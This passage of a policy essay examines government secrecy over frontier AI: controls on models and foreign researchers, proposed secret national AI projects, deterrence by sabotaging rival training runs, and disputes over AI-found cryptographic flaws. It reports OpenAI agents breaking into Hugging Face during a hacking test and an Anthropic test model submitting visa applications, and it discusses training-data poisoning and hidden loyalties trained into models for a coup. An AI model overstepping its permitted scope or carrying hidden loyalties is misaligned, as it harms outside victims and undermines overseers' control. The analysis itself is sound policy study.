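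These figures overstate how many people a ban would exclude. MacroPolo recorded where researchers had studied, not their citizenship, and many have since become permanent residents or citizens. Neither source counted the staff of frontier companies. Even a ban that affected a minority could remove people whom a laboratory cannot easily replace. The same difficulty makes RAND's highest security level hard to reach. Rozenshtein thinks that strict controls on weights would make it very difficult for American companies to hire the foreign talent their lead depends on.

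Supporters of a ban can answer that a hostile government has more power over its own citizens, especially if their families still live there. This risk is real, but nationality is a crude measure of it. The deemed-export rules do not cover permanent residents, who may have relatives under the same pressure. When a control applies worldwide, the rules also treat a Canadian researcher much like a Chinese one. Most leading Chinese researchers in America have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that, of 100 who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working in the United States.

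About a week before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that pointed in a different direction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. But it also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, or by early October, to help secure the most advanced AI. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* lists the help on offer, which includes:

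- warnings about threats and joint test attacks;
- assistance with vetting staff;
- shared research;
- better physical and computer security for data centres.

Vetting is the most important item for protecting algorithmic secrets, because a company can check a job applicant's references but cannot search intelligence files for links to foreign spy agencies. Aschenbrenner had called for this kind of government help, as had Gekker and colleagues. The memorandum lets companies choose whether to participate and does not itself bar foreign staff.

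*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government publish a clear, risk-based framework for such checks. It would focus on foreign staff in the most sensitive jobs, who can use unreleased models, open the weights and source code, or run dangerous tests. An employee who tests whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may receive an answer that export law already controls. Checks would be thorough for an engineer who can copy the weights and might not be needed for one who works on the billing page.

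The atomic bomb project offers evidence for both sides of this argument. A strict nationality rule would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, because he was still an Italian citizen. The US government even classed him as an enemy alien for part of 1942. If the rule had admitted citizens of allied countries, it would not have excluded the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, who became a British subject in 1942. But British security officers also vetted and cleared Fuchs several times. Risk-based vetting would let companies keep most of their researchers and would harm research less than a ban, but they would still need compartmentalized access and monitoring inside the laboratory.

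### The effect on allies

The order treated Britain and Japan the same way as Russia. Gizmodo reported that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption and Trump refused. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues in the institute's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the order showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight if Washington wished.

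Hurel expects two reactions. Allied governments may try harder to develop their own AI. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems planned what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Other countries may rely more on open-weight models, even if these trail the frontier by some months. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. American restrictions meant to keep AI from China could therefore bring customers and influence to Chinese companies.

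Several of the projects Hurel lists began before June, so the order did not cause the trend, though it may have strengthened it. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that the sudden loss of the models renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology. It is uncertain how long this effect will last, since the order lasted less than three weeks and customers got Fable 5 back.

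Hurel accepts some government control over access, but she wants shared, public criteria for who gets access and on what terms. The American review starts from a classified threshold that allies cannot see. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models for testing, but under published legal powers.

A longer order could damage American AI research as well as American sales. Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. If Lutnick had sent Google the same letter about a Gemini model, the company would have needed a licence to let some of the model's developers use it.

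## Proposals for a secret government AI project

The June order controlled who could use two finished models. Some people expect or want the government to take charge of the research itself, in a national project that would keep every important method secret from the day it was discovered. Such a project would also remove the main legal obstacle to classifying AI methods, which is that they are privately owned. By December 2026, no government had announced such a project. The published plans differ over who would know the secrets and who could stop those people from misusing them.

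### Four designs

Aschenbrenner's version, in *Situational Awareness*, was more a forecast than a wish. He thought that once officials understood superintelligence, they would not leave it to a San Francisco start-up. He expected the leading companies to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a core team of a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. Researchers and officials with security clearances would hold the secrets, perhaps sharing them with a few close allies such as Britain. The president's chain of command would control the project, and Congress would have to approve the funding. He preferred this to letting company chiefs command what might become the world's strongest weapon. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his hope of relying on "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided power between the branches of government.

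In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The recommendation involves less secrecy than the name suggests. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority in defence procurement for the equipment they need. It did not say who could know the methods or who would supervise the work. The companies could keep their own staff and laboratories, though officials could classify what the companies produced under the contracts.

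In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how the government could secure such a project. The authors, who founded the advisory company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured data centres with former special-forces soldiers to judge the sites' security.

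Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders had told them in an earlier investigation that foreign states regularly stole model weights, and one researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". In their view, the United States has no lead over China until it secures the laboratories. A national project would inherit some of the laboratories' weaknesses, because American data centres depend on Chinese components that would take years to replace. They therefore want new data centres designed for security from the start.

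Outsiders cannot check the claims about theft because the witnesses are anonymous, many passages in the public copy are redacted, and no public court case has shown a foreign state stealing frontier weights. The interviews are good evidence that people inside the companies worried about spying, but weaker evidence of what spies took.

Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or hire them under contract. They would combine the project with operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. To prevent abuse at home, they want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use a superintelligent system unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, so a similar chain of command would restrain everyone except the president, who would be the most dangerous person to leave unchecked.

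*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, with training runs at heavily guarded sites. National regulators would audit data centres and require notice of large training runs. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the regulators, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips.

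Some of this oversight could work without exposing any methods. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip was calculating.

In an allied project, more people in more countries would know the secrets, which would give spies more targets, but officials outside Washington could object to what the project was building. Belfield's plan also relies on frontier training remaining too large to hide. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Even this comparatively open design therefore gives governments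 a reason to keep such improvements secret.

| Design | Who would hold the secrets | Who would oversee them |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Cleared researchers and officials, perhaps with close allies | The president's chain of command and Congress |
| Review Commission | Contractors and the agencies that hire them | Not specified |
| Harris and Harris | A US project, with nationalised or contracted laboratories | A chain of command like the nuclear one |
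| Belfield | Allied governments and companies | National regulators and an international agency |

### False alarms

Governments that cannot see what a rival is building may overestimate it. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence came to expect a large Soviet fleet, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap" until spy planes found far fewer aircraft than expected. Fears of a "missile gap" followed in the late 1950s. Some American forecasts were that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, but in September 1961 American intelligence, aided by satellite photographs, estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap for years, but he could not settle the public argument because he kept his best evidence secret to protect the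 spy flights.

If a secret government project moved many of America's best AI researchers to a closed site, Chinese officials might assume that superintelligence was close and speed up their own work, even if the project was in trouble.

A supporter of secrecy can reply that photographs closed both gaps without the Soviet Union having to publish its missile designs. The United States could likewise let rivals see the size of its data centres while hiding its methods. That would help, but rivals would learn only how much physical compute it had. Published estimates are consistent with either a 4.4-fold or a 36-fold gain from two years of secret algorithmic progress, so a rival that knew the exact number of chips could still be wrong about effective compute by a factor of eight.

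### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for a secret race is self-defeating. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believe this too, they must treat an American project as a threat to their survival. They can keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, but if they can't, they may attack it before it succeeds.

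The United States could escape this dilemma if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have no race to win. It could also try to deceive them about its progress, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work because of the energy, supplies and staff such a project needs. If the rivals instead expected to win the race themselves, they would have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

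Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. A government that feared a rival's project could start by spying on it. It could then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or the weights. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so engineers might mistake subtle sabotage for an ordinary fault. If sabotage of this kind failed, the government could openly attack the cooling system or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.

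The result would be a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each superpower could wreck the other's bid for dominance, so neither would have much reason to make one. They doubt that a government could escape this standoff by burying its data centres, since construction would take three to five times as long, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage them. They also expect the Manhattan Project model to fail, because satellites could easily find a desert compound and many of its top researchers would be Chinese nationals.

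For this deterrent to work, each side must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on what each kind of sabotage would mean, build data centres away from cities and permit inspections. They warn that even a rumour of a fortified data centre could cause alarm. A government could follow this advice and still protect particular training methods, but it could not safely hide the existence and purpose of a bid for superintelligence.

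The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, however. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know when a rival's AI has started to improve itself, because the decisive step might be a new algorithm running in an existing data centre. Sabotage may also only delay a developer that keeps copies elsewhere. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a reply cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), called for changes to the proposal so that it would meet the conditions for deterrence. The 2026 paper predicts that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, which is a serious objection to any plan that depends on both sides limiting their attacks.

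Supporters of a national project can point out that private laboratories are already exposed to sabotage and are less well defended than a government project would be. This is a good argument for better security at the laboratories, whoever owns them, but a weaker one for a crash programme, which would give rivals more reason to attack.

### Whether rivals could agree to stop

Aschenbrenner expected a race whatever the United States did. Katzke and Futerman think two well-informed governments would prefer that neither built superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with points for each outcome. A state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. It gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back while the other races. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.)

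Suppose one state thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p points on average, while racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. With these numbers, holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a state needs only modest trust in the other to choose it.

The model's result depends on how much leaders value winning. If a government believes it can control superintelligence and assigns a solo victory a payoff of 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever it expects the other side to do. Katzke and Futerman respond that a victory which risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home cannot be worth more than mutual restraint. The model clarifies this dispute but doesn't settle it, because many people who want a race disagree with them about those risks.

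Secrecy also makes such an agreement harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman rely on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. They think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify than limits on most other AI, because superintelligence would require enormous data centres that a country could keep separate from its military systems. But they note that this advantage could shrink if better algorithms allowed a country to build superintelligence with much smaller training runs. If a government kept such an algorithm secret, other countries would find it harder to check whether that government had kept its promise to stop.

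Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect AI projects, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inspector could read a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied, so no foreign official would see the secrets. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

### Safety research behind closed doors

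In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an independent testing organisation, then examined the agents' behaviour and published its findings. If a classified project's agents carried out such an attack, the victim might never learn who was responsible, and METR's staff would need clearances to investigate and permission to publish.

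Some faults could also spread from one model to the next. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's answers by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. If spies corrupted a model that helped to train its successors, all of them might inherit the fault. An isolated project would make such an attack harder, but fewer people could notice one that succeeded.

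Supporters can reply that secret programmes have internal critics. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, whose scientists competed with those at Los Alamos and checked their work. An AI project could also have rival teams, as well as outside inspectors with security clearances. This would cost more, and it would work only if the inspectors could delay the project even when its leaders believed they were in a race.

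Delaney and Acharya propose a compromise in which private companies would have to tell the government about their most capable internal models, including how they use and protect them. The public would not get the details, which would also keep them from thieves. The same arrangement would be much less useful for a national project, because the government would be reporting to itself.

The government might also keep the methods that make AI stronger secret while publishing those that make it safer. American officials did something similar with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Without revealing how the weapons were designed, they spoke publicly about coded locks that prevent anyone from arming one without authorisation, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks.

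An official who had to sort AI methods into safe and dangerous ones would often find that a method belonged in both groups. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They were interested in it partly as a way to make AI pursue what people want, but it later also made chatbots far more useful.

Tests for dangerous behaviour, accounts of accidents and tools for monitoring a model are easier to share because they usually reveal little about how to build a stronger one. A government could publish most of these even if it classified every training method. But outside researchers still could not confirm that the safeguards worked on the secret model.

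### Power without public knowledge

Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in 1945, and most of the members of Congress who had voted to fund it did not know its purpose. The few people who did know also made decisions about risk for everyone else. Before the first test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that in an AI race officials might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent.

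A superintelligent system would also give its controllers power at home, including over the institutions that are supposed to supervise them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described in 2025 how AI could help a small group carry out a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models. Or a few people could have sole access to an AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A secret project would give the few people who control it this sole access, and its secrecy would make hidden loyalties harder to discover.

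Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligent system should put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse unlawful orders. Someone outside the project would need to verify that the system does this.

The main reply is that private companies already have many of these problems. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) describe companies' internal and often private AI development as a serious threat to society. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and congressional committees supervise secret intelligence programmes. A public project with strong supervision might therefore be safer than a private one without it. But voters and committees can restrain a government only if they act before it misuses the technology, and a fast, secret project would leave them little time.

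In *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI despite critics' objections. He thinks this control could last, unlike control over encryption, because a government could restrict chips and use the strongest AI to watch for competitors and stay ahead of them. He considers the security risks real and does not call for resisting government control. He wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organisations.

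That is more practical than demanding complete openness, and it would address the most serious weakness in the American designs, which place nearly everyone who knows the secrets under the president. It would also weaken secrecy, since each additional body with real knowledge of the project gives spies another target. The risk seems worth taking, because a stolen method usually loses its value over time, while a group that used AI to seize power might keep it forever.

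### The unpublished testing framework

The White House gave a small example of the problem in August 2026. It had developed a framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models in its voluntary 30-day review. Semafor reported that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Politico, cited by Semafor, reported that the checks would cover only the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones.

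AI safety advocates criticised the decision. Semafor's columnist conceded that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars, and that secrecy does nothing to build confidence in the officials doing the testing. But he thought the critics were worrying about the wrong thing, because the government did not yet have much to hide. Nobody can certify a model as safe, and he compared the state of the science to aviation in the 1920s, when aircraft were dangerous and engineers learned from crashes. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government an early look at new models, which could help with both cyber defence and attack, and which a government would want to keep private anyway.

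These defences support different amounts of secrecy. If the framework contains little, publishing it would do little harm. If it reveals how the government plans to use new models for hacking, officials have a good reason to withhold those parts. Test questions may also need to stay secret, because developers could train their models to pass the test. Neither reason applies to the rules on which models qualify, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. The White House hid those rules too, so companies and the public could not tell whether officials treated every developer alike. The dispute over Anthropic's models had raised the same doubt a month earlier.

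Leicht sees the decision as part of a gradual change, which he attributes to hurried officials rather than a malicious plan. No law required the companies to cooperate, but they did, partly because they feared what the government might do otherwise and partly because their own models alarmed them. He thinks the United States is already close to a public-private partnership "in all but name".

### The Super Intelligence Force

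President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Despite its name, it is not a secret project to build superintelligence, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be a research laboratory. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Because its leaders all belong to the executive branch, the Force does not provide the division of power that Leicht wants.

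The Force has announced no policy on whether companies should keep their training methods secret or whether the government should classify them. The announcement reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) does not mention the subject. The Force's first tasks concern what companies tell the government. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and that one leader will build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

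Clayton's public remarks suggest he favors more protection. After the first meeting, he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that companies and the government must guard against, and warned that people could use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable. In an earlier interview quoted by Townhall, he said that "the risk of not being first is high". These comments fit anything from better locks at company offices to classified research.

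The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the October founding memorandum, which says American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise". The task force is to organise prosecutions and advise on new laws, but the memorandum calls for proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation".

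Any wider plan is most likely to appear in the Force's report on the risks of AI and the government's role. The report is due by 12 February 2027, 120 days after the group adopted its charter on 15 October. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

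## The undisclosed cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about breakthroughs in mathematics and, in consultation with officials, kept the details from the public. They did this without a national AI project and, as far as outsiders know, without a classification order. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which cryptography was affected.

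### The warnings of 2 December

The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency said that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Quantum computers can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a large enough one could break RSA.

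On the same day, the NSA issued a second statement jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies concluded that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they reached this view together with the technology companies involved.

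The two statements are compatible. An attack that will take years to become practical, or that works against only a few systems, can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. The NSA was also mainly addressing operators of classified and military networks, whose messages may have to stay secret for decades. But neither statement supports Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*.

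The NSA's remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer algorithms meant to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards for it in 2024. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describe the advice to operators, who should:

- list every public-key algorithm they use and replace the old ones;
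- move secure connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic;
- identify equipment that they cannot update, and isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix at once;
- design systems so that they can swap one algorithm for another quickly.

The guidance accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. From 1 January 2027, agencies buying new equipment for national security systems must choose quantum-resistant algorithms. Late on 2 December, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's advice.

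### What outsiders do not know

On 2 December a US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published two days earlier, but would not name the companies that made the discovery. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* carries the Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves on 5 December, but did not say whether they had found the same weakness, how long an attack would take or whether it would need a quantum computer. It is also unknown whether any other company has made a similar disclosure.

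The recommended remedy, a move to post-quantum standards, narrows down which systems the discoveries could affect. OpenAI and Anthropic said that these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The standards replace older public-key systems, chiefly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and went further than the agencies, telling people to assume that anything using either system was compromised. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve.

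None of this identifies the flaw. Google had already recommended in March that organisations finish the change by 2029. The NSA probably would not suggest 3,072-bit RSA, even briefly, if it knew of a practical attack on it. But a foreign agency can watch which algorithms the briefed companies abandon first, much as Flerov noticed which articles had disappeared from physics journals.

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that there is no immediate danger. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of press reports from the same week, attributes his remarks to the *Financial Times*. The summary also reports that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause AI cryptography research, or to leave it to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with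 the agency. This request would restrict the research itself, whereas the NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s applied to finished papers.

No official or company has said whether anything is classified. Executive Order 13526 does not let officials classify private research, such as the companies' findings, unless the government owns or controls it, but the NSA could classify its own analysis of the findings. If the companies agreed to let the agency direct their teams, officials might claim that the government controls future results. The companies have not said whether they agreed to this.

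### Anthropic's lattice papers

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, containing results that unreleased Claude models had found. The papers concern two NIST standards, ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. One of the underlying problems can be written as a long list of equations in secret numbers, with a small random error added to each answer. The errors prevent school algebra from revealing the numbers, and nobody knows another method that is fast enough at the sizes in use, even on a quantum computer.

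ML-KEM and ML-DSA use "structured" lattices, in which the equations follow a pattern, to make keys smaller and calculations faster. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine a block of 65,536. Unstructured lattices are slower to use but give an attacker no pattern to exploit.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. It is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as the problem gets larger, but it isn't necessarily faster at the sizes people use. In an invented example, an old attack on a problem of size n needs 2^(n/4) steps and a new one needs 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new one is far slower. At n = 65,536, the new one is faster because it needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps, while the old one needs 2¹⁶³⁸⁴.

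Anthropic had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers that included some of those cryptographers, published its initial assessment on the same day as the papers. It found that attacking today's standards this way would take a "galactic" number of quantum operations, at least 302 digits long (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026)). The attack would therefore require far more computation than the best existing ones, which are themselves impractical.

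The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, so its verdict applies to the present version. Panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thinks the gap between theory and practice will still be very large. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The reviewers urged organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. They also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that one failure would not expose everything.

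According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, cautioned that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they target do not exist yet. Mathematicians can still check the proofs, and anyone who thinks the panel has underestimated the attack can try to show it, but neither is possible with the undisclosed weaknesses behind the NSA's warning.

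### Secret results and secret methods

The December discoveries are results that AI models helped researchers find, not the training methods that enabled the models to find them. A company can disclose either without the other. Anthropic published its lattice proofs without explaining how it had trained the model, and OpenAI had done the same with its mathematical manuscripts in October. DeepSeek, by contrast, published a training method that others can use to obtain results DeepSeek has never seen.

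The arguments for secrecy also differ. People who rely on a weak cipher urgently need to know it is weak so they can replace it, whereas publishing a better training method mainly helps other developers. A flaw in a cipher also becomes less useful to spies as people stop using the cipher, so there is a natural point to publish it. A training method stays valuable until somebody finds a better one, so its owner has no similar reason to release it.

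Mathematical results are probably harder to keep exclusive, because a rival can look for the same flaw with little equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within months, so it is plausible that another laboratory will too, especially if its model is as strong.

Hiding such a result nevertheless depends partly on protecting the model. A thief who copied the model might get it to find the flaw again, even if the company had locked away the original proof. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. However, Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) notes that only days before the joint statement, the *Financial Times* reported that neither company was secure against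 spying by foreign states.

### Withholding a flaw that takes years to repair

In coordinated disclosure, security researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw first and tell the public only after there has been time to fix it. This works well for a web browser because one company can quickly update most users' copies.

There is less reason to delay disclosure when hardly anyone uses the product. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The weakness cut the estimated work needed to break the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, so open publication removed the weak scheme before anyone had to depend on it.

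No single maker can repair a flaw in the mathematics of a widely used public-key system. Companies and governments around the world have to replace the system in browsers, servers, bank cards and industrial machines, some of which cannot accept a new algorithm. In earlier guidance, the NSA estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). An order President Trump signed in June 2026 sets shorter deadlines, requiring agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the rest by 2035.

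The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later. Suppose a ministry sends a message with old encryption in 2028 and needs it to stay secret for 20 years. A spy who records it has until 2048 to obtain a working attack. Replacing the encryption in 2030 would protect only later messages. Withholding the flaw may delay the spy from reading the 2028 message, but publishing the flaw might persuade the ministry to upgrade before sending it.

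The government and the companies disclosed that weaknesses exist and how to avoid them, but not how to exploit them. This approach is more workable for cryptography than for most software, where programmers must know what is wrong before they can fix it. An operator can switch from RSA to ML-KEM without understanding a new attack on RSA. That is a strong reason to withhold the details for a time, though foreign laboratories also learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

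### The dispute over disclosure

Prince defended the delay on 2 and 3 December. He called the discovery "a big deal" but said the researchers had been responsible and that there was time before any techniques became public (TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026)). On 3 December, Knodel (2026) argued in *How to Respond Not if but When* that in some cases "responsible communication means waiting to communicate". She was writing mainly about the lattice papers and wanted journalists and officials to rely on independent cryptographers, standards bodies and established disclosure channels.

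The weeks before those papers came out show how badly partial secrecy can fail. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly withholding cryptographic discoveries. Two days later he wrote that a theoretical breakthrough was coming that would not endanger systems in use, but rumours still spread that the internet was broken. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website, and many people took the panel's existence as proof of a disaster. The same day the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, so anyone who guesses the text can confirm it by computing the hash again. By 7:10 the next morning someone had worked out the title.

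The mathematician Elliot Glazer accused Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the paper secret for weeks of causing "unnecessary panic". Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft, asked on 1 December why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). Their criticism is persuasive for the lattice result, which gave attackers nothing they could use, but less so for withholding a flaw in deployed cryptography, where the details could do harm.

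Secrecy about the December discoveries causes other problems. A hospital with thousands of old devices and a limited budget cannot tell which to replace first if it doesn't know which algorithm is weak or how soon an attack might work. The public must also trust organisations with interests of their own. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and might like to keep a useful flaw to itself, although urging people to abandon vulnerable systems would work against that aim. Cloudflare's shares rose more than 10 per cent after the warnings, and Anthropic's more than 5 per cent. There is no evidence that anyone traded on the secret, but the companies that know most about the danger also sell services that people may buy to avoid it.

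In the same week, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her to defend their testing. Her argument counts against the NSA's reported request for a pause, but also implies that withholding a discovery can only delay adversaries.

CIRG wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A record of failed attacks on ML-KEM would help organisations decide whether to trust it, and would usually be of little use to attackers. The companies could not publish a complete record yet, because readers would suspect a weakness in any common algorithm missing from the list of those that resisted.

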